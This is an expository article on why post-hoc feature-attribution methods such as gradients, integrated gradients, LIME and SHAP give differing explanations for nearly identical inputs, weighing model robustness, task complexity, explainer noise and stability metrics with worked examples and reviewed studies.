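# Why post-hoc explanations of nearly identical inputs can disagree: model robustness versus task complexity

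## What it means for explanations of similar inputs to disagree

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a review, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as dividing the credit or blame for a model's numerical output f(x) among the features of the input x.

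In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) computed an attribution for a film-review sentence that a language model had correctly classified as positive. The word "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02, as one would hope. But only 3.1% of words more positive than "memorable" scored 0.48 or more, so its high score doesn't mean that strongly positive words generally score as high. People nevertheless look at the explanation of one case and apply it to the next similar one.

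Attributions of this kind are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure, called the explanation method, computes after the model is trained. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) lists energy systems, healthcare and finance among the fields where explaining a model's decisions has become essential.

A model can make the same prediction for two nearly identical inputs, but the attributions for those predictions can look nothing alike. Explanation stability is the degree to which similar inputs receive similar explanations, and popular methods often have little of it. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the model, which may react to tiny changes that should not matter. But the task itself may change abruptly between the two inputs, in which case a good model has to change with it. The explanation method may also work poorly,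 so the two attributions reveal little about the model or the task.

### Four explanation methods

The simplest method is the gradient. It measures how fast the output changes when each feature moves by a tiny amount:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the gradient to image classifiers. They reasoned that, very close to a given image, a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, whose weights are given by the gradient. A saliency map is a picture that shows the size of the derivative at every pixel.

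A feature's gradient can be zero even when that feature determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone raised the output. The paper's method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies each component by the change in that feature. The attributions add up exactly to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline.

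*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, a method that explains a model's prediction without access to the model's internals. LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the closest copies most. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

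SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and v(S) is the output one would expect knowing only the features in the set S. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

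φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that excludes feature i, n is the number of features, and the factorials give the fraction of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and the output expected when no features are known. We can define v(S) in more than one way. The easiest definition to compute by hand sets every feature outside S to a fixed baseline value.

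These methods measure different things and can disagree about the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally between x₁ and x₂, and they call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Such disagreement between methods is a separate problem from instability, in which a single method gives conflicting explanations for two neighbouring inputs.

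### Measuring instability

The usual yardstick comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They started from the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Taken over all inputs this would be useless for explanations, since nobody expects a photograph of a dog and one of a fire engine to have similar saliency maps. So they restricted it to a small neighbourhood. Write E(x) for the explanation of input x. The local Lipschitz estimate is

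L̂(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

If the explanation moves by 2 while the input moves by 0.1, the ratio is 20, and L̂(x) is the worst such ratio in the neighbourhood. (Their paper prints "argmax", which strictly means the neighbour that produces the largest ratio, but they use the formula for the ratio itself.)

They wanted the number to be small for two reasons. First, an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant around it. Second, if it does, one can use the simple explanation in place of the complicated model, at least nearby.

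The maximum is hard to find because many explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end, so a search can't follow a gradient, and each evaluation takes time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial point based on the earlier ones, with ε = 0.1 and a budget of 200 evaluations (40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower). Such a search can miss the worst neighbour, so its results are best read as lower bounds. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compared each example only with the real test examples within ε of it.

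Their first demonstration used two classifiers on a made-up two-dimensional dataset. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier. For a small neural network on the same data, the explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points. The comparison is a useful control because the explanation methods stayed the same and only the model changed.

They then ran LIME and SHAP on random forests trained on benchmark datasets and found pairs of extremely close inputs with considerably different explanations, including one pair from a dataset of Boston house prices. They also searched about 600 test cases from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, for the pair with the largest ratio under a logistic regression model.

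They compared seven methods on images of handwritten digits. The methods included the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes. Adding faint random noise to a digit barely changed the network's predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion. A companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), reports that the probability changed by at most 0.0001 in a similar test.

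The best-known example is a photograph of a bull mastiff, classified by a ResNet, a standard deep image network. It was paired with a slightly altered copy from a search for the alteration that would change the saliency map the most. The copy is mostly indistinguishable from the original by eye, and the network classified both as "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two saliency maps are remarkably different. The estimate takes so much computation on images of this size that it was made for only a few, so the example shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

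Across the experiments, methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than methods that use gradients, partly because LIME samples at random. In the companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola drew the broader conclusion that most methods "are not robust, even when the underlying model they are trying to explain is". Their evidence that the models were robust is that the predicted probabilities hardly changed, but a model's gradient can change sharply while its output stays nearly the same, as in the first worked example below. In the workshop paper, they also ask whether explanations of a model that is not robust should be stable at all.

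Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) still use the estimate in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, where they computed it for six current image networks, with 50 random perturbations for each of 100 photographs. For integrated gradients, the values ranged from 0.011 to 0.035, depending on the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned that no single value is the right one and that the estimate is only good for comparing methods. Even comparisons can mislead, because a method that produces smaller numbers gets a smaller estimate. On one of the networks, a variant of integrated gradients that weights features by their squared gradients scored about 75 times lower than the original. Myana and colleagues also report a relative measure, which divides the change in the explanation by the size of the explanation and the change in the input by the size of the input. On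 that measure, the variant's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.6, so most of the gap came from the difference in scale.

Explanations can also be unstable when the neighbour is not chosen as the worst case. This matters because one might object that nobody will meet the worst neighbour in practice. Sengupta and colleagues measured the average change under small, ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise. They reported that gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable in tests on brain recordings, motion-sensor data, Norwegian electricity demand and small images.

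### Where an unstable explanation can come from

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and classified the ways explanations go wrong. They want developers to check faithfulness first, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation is misleading, whatever its other merits. They call faithful explanations "unstable" only when a single method gives contradictory explanations for similar cases with similar outcomes, and they classify disagreements between methods separately.

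The first cause they list is the explanation method. They note that much of the literature treats instability as a technical fault in the method that needs fixing.

Other studies trace the disagreement to the model, and here Bove and colleagues briefly mention three causes without separating them. First, the model may lack robustness, which is the degree to which its behaviour stays the same under small input changes that should not matter. Second, the model may be complex, in that its own function changes abruptly from place to place, whatever the task requires. Third, the task may be complex. Every task has a target function, the true relation between inputs and outcomes that the model is supposed to learn, and task complexity is how abruptly that function, or the set of features it depends on, changes between nearby inputs. In all three cases the model's local behaviour shifts sharply,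 so a faithful explanation has to shift with it.

The last cause is that the person reading the explanation may not share the standard of similarity built into the mathematics. For example, in their companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show explanations from the COMPAS data for two people who differ only in the variable that records whether someone is African American. To anyone checking for discrimination, these two are as alike as two people can be, and different explanations would be alarming; Bove and colleagues mention that users may take instability as proof of unfairness. But if the variable takes the values 0 and 1, the two people are 1 unit apart. The 2018 experiments looked for neighbours within a radius of 0.1, so by that standard these two are not neighbours.

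The list is sensible, but it comes from a reading of the literature and includes no test for telling the causes apart. Bove and colleagues leave a diagnostic framework to future work. They cite the self-explaining networks paper twice in the same passage, once among studies that place the cause in the explanation method and once among those that place it in the model. The causes are easy to confuse because they look the same from the outside, with two close inputs getting the same prediction but different attributions.

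### Two worked examples

Two small functions make the difference between a model problem and a task problem concrete.

In the first, the rippling model, the task could hardly be easier. The target function is y = x₁, and x₂ is irrelevant. Suppose a model has learned this almost perfectly, but with a tiny, rapid ripple on top:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000 x₂)

The ripple never takes the output more than 0.01 away from the right answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly register it. But differentiating the sine multiplies the 0.01 by 1000, and the gradient is

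∇f = (1, 10 cos(1000 x₂))

At the input (1, 0), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 10). If x₂ changes to 0.00314, the output is still 1 to four decimal places, but the gradient becomes (1, −10), because 1000 × 0.00314 is almost exactly π and the cosine flips from 1 to −1. According to the gradient, x₂ matters ten times as much as x₁ at both points, in opposite directions, even though x₂ does not matter at all for the task.

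The explanation changes by 20 when the input changes by only 0.00314, a ratio of about 6,370. The model has high curvature, which is the rate at which its gradient changes as the input changes. Its curvature reaches 10,000, while the target function's is zero everywhere. The model is robust if judged by its output, which is very steady, but not if judged by its gradient.

Something like this happens in real networks. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They conjectured that much of the speckle in saliency maps comes from such "essentially meaningless local variations", and pointed out that ordinary training gives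 no reason to expect smooth derivatives. Their plot of these fluctuations covers only one pixel of one image.

The second example is the switching task. Think of a courier who charges by distance for parcels under 3 kg and by volume for anything heavier. With x₁ as the weight,

y = x₂ if x₁ < 3, and y = x₃ otherwise

If x₂ and x₃ both equal 5 and x₁ moves from 2.99 to 3.01, the outcome stays at 5, but its gradient changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), so all the credit moves from x₂ to x₃. The target function itself behaves this way, so a perfect model does too. Smoothing the model until the credit shifted gradually would make it predict the wrong price for some parcels near 3 kg.

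For this pair, the ratio of explanation change to input change is about 71, far below the rippling model's 6,370. But a large ratio doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad. If the two parcels weigh 2.9999 and 3.0001 kg, the ratio is about 7,070, and it grows without limit as their weights approach 3 kg from either side. The gradient of the target function does distinguish the examples, since it is (1, 0) at both points of the rippling pair but changes across the switching pair. We can look up this gradient because the examples are made up, but in a real task no one has a formula for the target function.

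The explanation method matters too. The table below shows the attributions for both pairs, with a baseline of zero for SHAP and integrated gradients.

| Method | Rippling model, at (1, 0) and then (1, 0.00314) | Switching task, at x₁ = 2.99 and then 3.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 10), then (1, −10) | (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1) |
| SHAP | (1, 0), then (1, 0) | (0, 5, 0), then (0, 2.5, 2.5) |
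| Integrated gradients | (1, 0), then (1, 0) | (0, 5, 0), then (0, 4.98, 0.02) |

SHAP and integrated gradients do not detect the ripple, because both compare the input with a distant baseline, and over that distance the ripple adds nothing to the output. Whether LIME detects it depends on the width of the neighbourhood used for the fit. One full ripple is only 0.0063 wide, so a straight line fitted across a much wider neighbourhood would have a slope near zero in x₂, while a line fitted inside a single ripple would not.

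The comparison with the baseline also affects explanations in the switching task. SHAP moves half the credit, while integrated gradients move almost none because nearly the whole path from zero lies where x₁ is below 3. At 3.01 kg, integrated gradients therefore still assign 4.98 of the 5 units to x₂, the distance, even though changing the distance at that point would not alter the price.

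## When the explanation method is the cause

Blaming the model or the task for two conflicting attributions only makes sense if the attributions reflect what the model does. LIME samples at random, for example, so it can give different attributions for two inputs that the model treats exactly the same way. Someone who blamed the model for that difference might retrain it unnecessarily, while someone who blamed the task would look for an abrupt change that isn't there.

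### Explaining the same input several times

The simplest test is to explain one input repeatedly without changing anything. The model, the input and the prediction stay the same, so any difference between the runs comes from random sampling inside the explanation method. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies the test to LIME on images, where LIME scores whole regions rather than single pixels. The paper measures how well the runs agree on which regions matter most:

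consistency = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ ρ(run a, run b)

The sum covers every pair among the R runs. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two runs rank the regions in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. A few runs are often enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that its stability estimates for LIME and SHAP hardly depended on the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs seemed to exaggerate the differences between features.

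In practice, SHAP also varies from run to run. With n features, an exact calculation needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of features for each feature, so most software approximates it. KernelSHAP, a common version, samples some of the sets and fills in the missing features from a small sample of other rows in the data, known as the background. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that confidently rejects a loan application. In one run, the three most important features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model and application, the top three are savings, checking account status and credit history.

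To find out how typical this is, Hwang and colleagues explained each input five times, with 100 background rows per run, on four tabular datasets. For a neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. For the same kind of network on two small datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. With several kinds of model on the borrower data, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones.

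Hwang and colleagues also compared the effects of randomness in the model and in the explanation method. They either retrained the model with a new random seed and kept the explainer the same, or kept the model and drew a new background sample. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while a new background changed them more on the two with about 45,000. They could not control all of KernelSHAP's internal sampling, so the changes measured with a new background also include some from that sampling. With a large dataset, an analyst who skips the repeat test could easily blame the model for noise that comes from the explainer.

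Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used the test to set a noise floor, which is how far an attribution moves when nothing has changed. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bracket and measured how far the attribution for age moved in 120 cases. KernelSHAP's attributions moved 2.4 to 59 times as far as the noise floor across all six sets of brackets. LIME's exceeded the floor for only two sets. Without the floor, LIME's movements for the other four sets would also have looked like real effects.

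A change below the floor may still be real. Patel used the same random draws before and after changing the ages, which cancels much of the noise, while the floor comes from comparing runs with different draws. Fixing the draws also reduces noise when comparing two neighbouring inputs, but a user who runs LIME twice without fixing them still gets all the noise.

The repeat test can show that an explanation method causes disagreement, but it can't rule the method out. The gradient and integrated gradients always pass because they involve no sampling. A method can also become repeatable by using less information. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background as a few cluster centres, most of the variation between runs disappeared. But on the borrower data, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from the full-background list by more than the study's threshold for disagreement.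 The researchers point out that compressing the background changes the quantity SHAP estimates, so this gap isn't simply an error.

Even an exact calculation can give credit where a feature has no effect. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, analyse a function much like the switching task:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₆ < 0, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ if x₆ > 0

Where x₆ is negative, x₃ has no effect on the output. But if the features are independent, exact SHAP still gives x₃ an attribution of K a₃(x₃ − the average of x₃), where K is proportional to the probability that x₆ is positive. This is because SHAP includes feature sets in which x₆ is unknown, where it averages over both halves of the function. Amoukou and Brunel report a similar problem with LIME.

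They consider this a basic flaw in a local explanation. One could reply that SHAP is meant to compare the prediction with an average over the data, and x₃ matters for that average. Either way, an attribution on one side of the switch partly reflects the model's behavior on the other side. Attributions therefore change less across the switch than the model does, so a method can hide an abrupt change as well as create a false one.

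### When the measure exaggerates the disagreement

Sometimes two explanations are much more alike than the reported score suggests. For images, researchers often take the k most important pixels in each attribution and count how many appear in both:

top-k overlap = |S ∩ T| / k

Here S and T are the two sets of top pixels. The measure counts only exact matches. If every important pixel in a sparse map moved one place to the left, the overlap could fall to zero, although the map would look practically the same to a person.

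Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, also count near misses. A pixel in T counts if it lies within w rows and w columns of any pixel in S, so w = 1 allows a 3 × 3 square around each pixel in S. They tested integrated gradients on images altered to displace the top pixels as much as possible. On two standard sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing, the ordinary top-100 overlap was near 40%, but it rose above 90% with w = 1.

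Kamath and colleagues also found that the ordinary overlap made random noise look about as damaging as a deliberate attack. On photographs, random noise reduced the ordinary overlap for integrated gradients to 26%, but the overlap with w = 3 was 71%. A second problem is that the top pixels often cluster in one small part of the image. For one picture of a flower, the ordinary overlap after an attack was 0.14, but it was 0.95 when they chose top pixels that were spread out and allowed a 5 × 5 square around each.

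These results show that some of the reported instability is trivial, but a more lenient measure also raises the score that unrelated maps get by chance. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each map's 100 top pixels were scattered at random, the 3 × 3 squares around them would cover nearly 70% of the image, so two unrelated maps would score nearly 70% on the lenient measure and only 13% on the strict one. Real maps are more clustered, which lowers the chance score, but part of the jump from 40% to 90% must come from the easier test.

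Kamath and colleagues also ran a survey in which about 70% of the answers favoured the lenient measure. This is weak support because they counted an answer in its favour if the person saw no difference between the maps, saw a difference but found both relevant to the image, or preferred the altered map. Only a preference for the original map counted for the strict measure.

Rankings can also mislead on tabular data, which has no neighbouring pixels, when features are nearly tied. If two features score 0.101 and 0.100, a tiny change can swap their ranks. This probably explains some of what Hwang and colleagues found. Practically none of their pairs of runs exceeded the disagreement threshold for the distance between the two sets of scores, but 24% to 49% of pairs for one type of network, depending on the dataset, exceeded the threshold for the top three features. Their distance threshold was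 generous, though, because they derived it from attributions that divide a fixed amount of credit at random.

Patel found the reverse pattern. The attribution for age moved well beyond SHAP's noise floor, though the top three features typically stayed the same. Someone who only wanted to know which features mattered most would not have noticed the change, but it would have affected a comparison of the weights given to age and occupation. Feature rankings and attribution sizes therefore can't substitute for each other, and a swap in rank between two features means little unless the gap between their attributions is larger than the noise floor.

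### Taking the model's behaviour into account

The Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that this assumes the model behaves the same way on both inputs. They trained a small network to separate points arranged in circles, then moved some of the points very slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but the internal representation (the activity of the network's hidden units) sometimes moved close to that of the other class. They argue that the explanation should change in such cases.

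They therefore propose three measures, which all start from the relative change in the explanation, ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖. Each divides it by something different and takes the worst case over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class:

- Relative input stability divides by the relative change in the input, ‖(x − x′) / x‖.
- Relative representation stability divides by the relative change in a hidden layer, ‖(L(x) − L(x′)) / L(x)‖.
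- Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's raw scores, or logits, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

If a denominator is extremely small, a fixed minimum value replaces it. Despite the names, a higher number means a less stable explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, up to a scaling factor, relative input stability can't exceed relative representation stability times the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layer. So if the hidden layer changes a lot when the input changes slightly, attributions can be very unstable even when the method follows the layer closely. In their tests the bound always held, but it averaged more than three times the measured value.

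They tested the measures on three tabular datasets (German credit applications, COMPAS and US incomes), using a logistic regression and a neural network for each. For every dataset and model, they drew 100 test points, made 50 slightly altered copies of each, and explained them all with six methods, plus random attributions as a control. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average.

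Relative input stability gave lower numbers than the other two measures for every method. The three measures divide by different quantities, so the lower numbers don't mean that explanations are more stable with respect to inputs.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, change which inputs count as similar in the first place. Two images can look alike to a person while the model responds to them quite differently, and they don't want to hold that against the explanation method. Let F(x) be the model's logit for the predicted class. An input x′ counts as similar to x only if

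|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the attribution for x and the attributions for similar inputs. Lower is better.

Adding noise is a poor way to find such inputs. In one of their examples, the model misclassified about half the noisy copies, even though each pixel value stayed within 0.05 of the original. So for each image they trained a generative adversarial network, which learned to make variations of the image that the model still put in the same class. A generative adversarial network is a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones.

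Kiourti and colleagues tested whether their measure depends on model quality by training a good and a bad network on each of three datasets. The good and bad networks had accuracies of 99.1% and 69.0% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. Only their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order on the good and the bad network. An older measure, based on nearby training images of the same class, ranked integrated gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one.

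Kiourti and colleagues conclude that the new measure reveals weaknesses of the method rather than of the network. The evidence for this is thin. The measure uses absolute distances, so like the Lipschitz estimate it favours methods that produce small numbers, whether the network is good or bad. It would also favour a method that ignored the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation is the most stable possible, but useless. Similarly, in Kiourti and colleagues' own results, SmoothGrad came second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, their measure of whether the attributions match the effect of removing features.

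The outputs counted as similar weren't very close either. Kiourti and colleagues set δ to 5, and a drop of 5 in one logit, with the others unchanged, divides the odds of that class by about 148. They chose a large value to cover as many images of the same class as possible. The penalty in their printed training formula also falls to zero once the logit has dropped by δ or more, so it pushes the generated images away from the original output.

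### Trying the measures on the worked examples

A model can give the same output for different reasons, and a tighter δ would not solve this problem. In the switching task, parcels of 2.99 and 3.01 kg both cost 5, so they count as similar however small δ is. But the price depends on distance for one and on volume for the other, so the correct gradients differ.

Suppose the parcel being explained weighs 2.99 kg and half the similar parcels weigh 3.01 kg. On Kiourti and colleagues' measure, the gradient scores 0.71, integrated gradients score about 0.01, and a constant explanation scores a perfect 0. Anyone relying on the measure would reject the gradient and keep integrated gradients, although only the gradient is right about a 3.01 kg parcel.

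Relative output stability has the same weakness. The table shows the results for the gradient in both worked examples. The gradient is exactly correct for the model in every case, so a measure that isolated faults in the method would be low throughout. Agarwal and colleagues' formula divides feature by feature, which fails when an attribution is zero, as several are here. The table therefore divides each change by the overall size of the explanation, input or layer, with a minimum denominator of 0.0001.

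| Change in the explanation divided by change in | Switching task, 2.99 and 3.01 kg | Rippling model, (1, 0) and (1, 0.00314) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 543 | 634 |
| Hidden layer (one possible design) | 1 | 1,250 |
| Output | 14,100 | 19,900 |

The output row depends almost entirely on the assumed minimum. Because the outputs are equal or nearly equal, a small enough minimum would make the scores arbitrarily large.

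Comparing representations can help determine whether the explanation method is the cause. The 1 in the table assumes a network with one hidden unit that carries the distance for light parcels and another that carries the volume for heavy ones. At 3 kg the hidden layer jumps from (5, 0) to (0, 5), a relative change as large as the gradient's, so the comparison correctly rules out the method as the cause.

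But the result depends on the layer used, and Agarwal and colleagues' formula doesn't specify one. An early layer that copied the input would give 543 again, and the last layer would give the same result as the output.

Comparing representations is less helpful for the rippling model. Suppose its hidden units hold x₁ and sin(1000x₂). The sine is almost exactly zero at both points, so the hidden layer barely changes, but the sine is rising at one point and falling at the other. Someone who compares only the units' values will miss this change in slope and wrongly blame the explanation method.

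Even when the hidden layer does change sharply between nearly identical inputs, we learn only that the explanation method tracked the model's behavior. The task may have required that change, or it may be an accident of training.

### Splitting the change into two parts

Myana and colleagues separate the model's contribution from the method's mathematically, for their own variant of integrated gradients. Like the original, it moves in small steps from a baseline to the input. At each step the model's output changes a little, and the method divides that change among the features according to weights that add up to 1:

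wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature gives most of the credit to the features with the largest gradients, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

If the input changes slightly, the attribution of feature i changes by approximately

∫ wᵢ Δḟ dt + ∫ Δwᵢ ḟ dt

where ḟ is the rate at which the output changes along the path and Δ marks the effect of the altered input. In the first integral, called the model response, the output changes differently but the weights stay the same. In the second, the weight variation, the output changes as before but the method divides the credit differently. Myana and colleagues prove an upper limit for each. The limit on the weight variation shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, while the limit on the model response doesn't depend on τ at all.

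Myana and colleagues call both the model response and the weight variation informative, because the weights show which feature matters. But they also describe the limit on the model response as the change a faithful method should reflect, which comes close to treating the model response as real and the weight variation as an artefact.

A change in attribution that comes entirely from weight variation can still be correct, as it is in the switching task. Distance and volume are both 5, so the price rises from the zero baseline at the same rate for the 2.99 kg and 3.01 kg parcels. The model response is therefore zero, and the whole change in the attribution is weight variation. The attribution should still change, because the price has stopped depending on distance.

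Raising the temperature would suppress this change along with any noise. With τ = 3, which Myana and colleagues found effective for several image networks, a 2.99 kg parcel would get an attribution of about (1.47, 2.06, 1.47). Weight and volume would each receive more than a quarter of the credit, although only distance affects the price in that range. (The right temperature depends on the size of the gradients, so nobody should expect 3 to suit this example, but the direction of the effect is general.)

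Their experiments do show that stability depends heavily on the explanation method. On six image networks, the relative measure of instability ranged from 19 to 134 for integrated gradients and from 0.8 to 4.9 for the new variant. Depending on the network, the new variant was 4 to 84 times more stable. Both methods explained the same networks, so the gap must come from the methods.

Any method looks stable if it spreads credit evenly, but Myana and colleagues also tested the variant by removing or restoring pixels in order of importance, and it did about as well as the best alternatives. So at least on these networks, a method can rank the pixels well without much of the instability of integrated gradients. These tests don't depend on the size of the attributions, so they can't show whether the sizes were right.

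### When the choice of method changes which model looks stable

Explanation methods can disagree about which models are stable, so explanation stability depends on the method as well as the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026) found this disagreement in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and explained the predictions with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Both methods use gradients from a late layer to highlight regions of the image, but LayerCAM weights each location separately, while Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature maps.

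Elangovan and Ting measured the stability between two maps as the area highlighted in both divided by the area highlighted in either. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 scored 0.777 and DenseNet201 scored 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed, and DenseNet201 scored 0.690 to InceptionV3's 0.643. The comparison covered 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages of training, so corrected mistakes can't explain the result.

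The third network, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods, so they overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal. When they measured the correlation between the two maps instead, ResNet50V2 came first with both methods. The choice of measure therefore changed the ranking more than the choice of method did.

A bigger limitation here is that Elangovan and Ting compared explanations of the same image before and after fine-tuning, not explanations of two nearly identical images. Myana and colleagues did compare photographs with slightly altered copies, and which network looked more stable depended on the explanation method. On their relative measure, with integrated gradients, a ResNet101 scored 30 and a newer network, EVA-02, scored 134, so the ResNet looked more than four times as stable. With SmoothGrad, the ResNet scored 102 and EVA-02 scored 17, so EVA-02 looked six times as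 stable.

A researcher who used only one of these methods could have reached a confident conclusion about which network was more robust, and the other method's results would have contradicted it. Elangovan and Ting want anyone who claims that a model's explanations are stable to test at least two methods based on different mathematical principles, or to limit the claim to the method they used.

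## The case that the model lacks robustness

When two nearly identical inputs get very different attributions and the explanation method is not the cause, the model must treat the inputs differently in some way, even though its predictions match. People who blame the model argue that the task never required this difference. Training pushes a network toward correct outputs on the training examples but does little to control how steeply the output changes around them. The slopes can therefore be erratic, and a faithful method's attributions will reflect that.

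Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attribute the difference between the saliency maps of two nearly identical inputs to the network. They write that the gradient "correctly captures the infinitesimal sensitivity at the two inputs".

### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes to an image, δ, that would alter its explanation I as much as possible:

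maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same predicted class

D measures how different the two explanations are. One version of the search lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as it could, and a third raised the scores in a region the researchers had picked.

Each search ran for up to 300 steps on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The explanation methods were the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input. The predicted class never changed and the model's confidence barely changed, but the maps changed a lot. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the attributions moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to disturb.

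Random noise also changed the explanations. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from each pixel value (which normally runs from 0 to 255), fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. But Kamath and colleagues later found that this strict overlap measure exaggerates the effect of noise, and Ghorbani and colleagues note in their appendix that random noise left the overall shape of the maps much the same. The deliberate attacks are better evidence that the explanations changed in a way that matters.

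Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explanation match a picture of their choice. They altered the image step by step to reduce

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output and γ sets how much weight to give to keeping the output constant. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the explanation of a photograph of a cat. In another, the saliency map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

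One experiment tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, using VGG-16, a standard image network. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. Steady outputs therefore don't guarantee steady explanations.

### Curvature times distance

The gradient is itself a function of the input, so we can work out how much it changes between two inputs by adding up its rate of change along the way. With a single feature, f′(x + δ) − f′(x) is the integral of the second derivative f″ from x to x + δ. With many features, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the derivative for feature i changes as feature j moves. Along the straight line from x to x + δ,

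∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt

If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H* on that line, it follows that

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ H* × ‖δ‖

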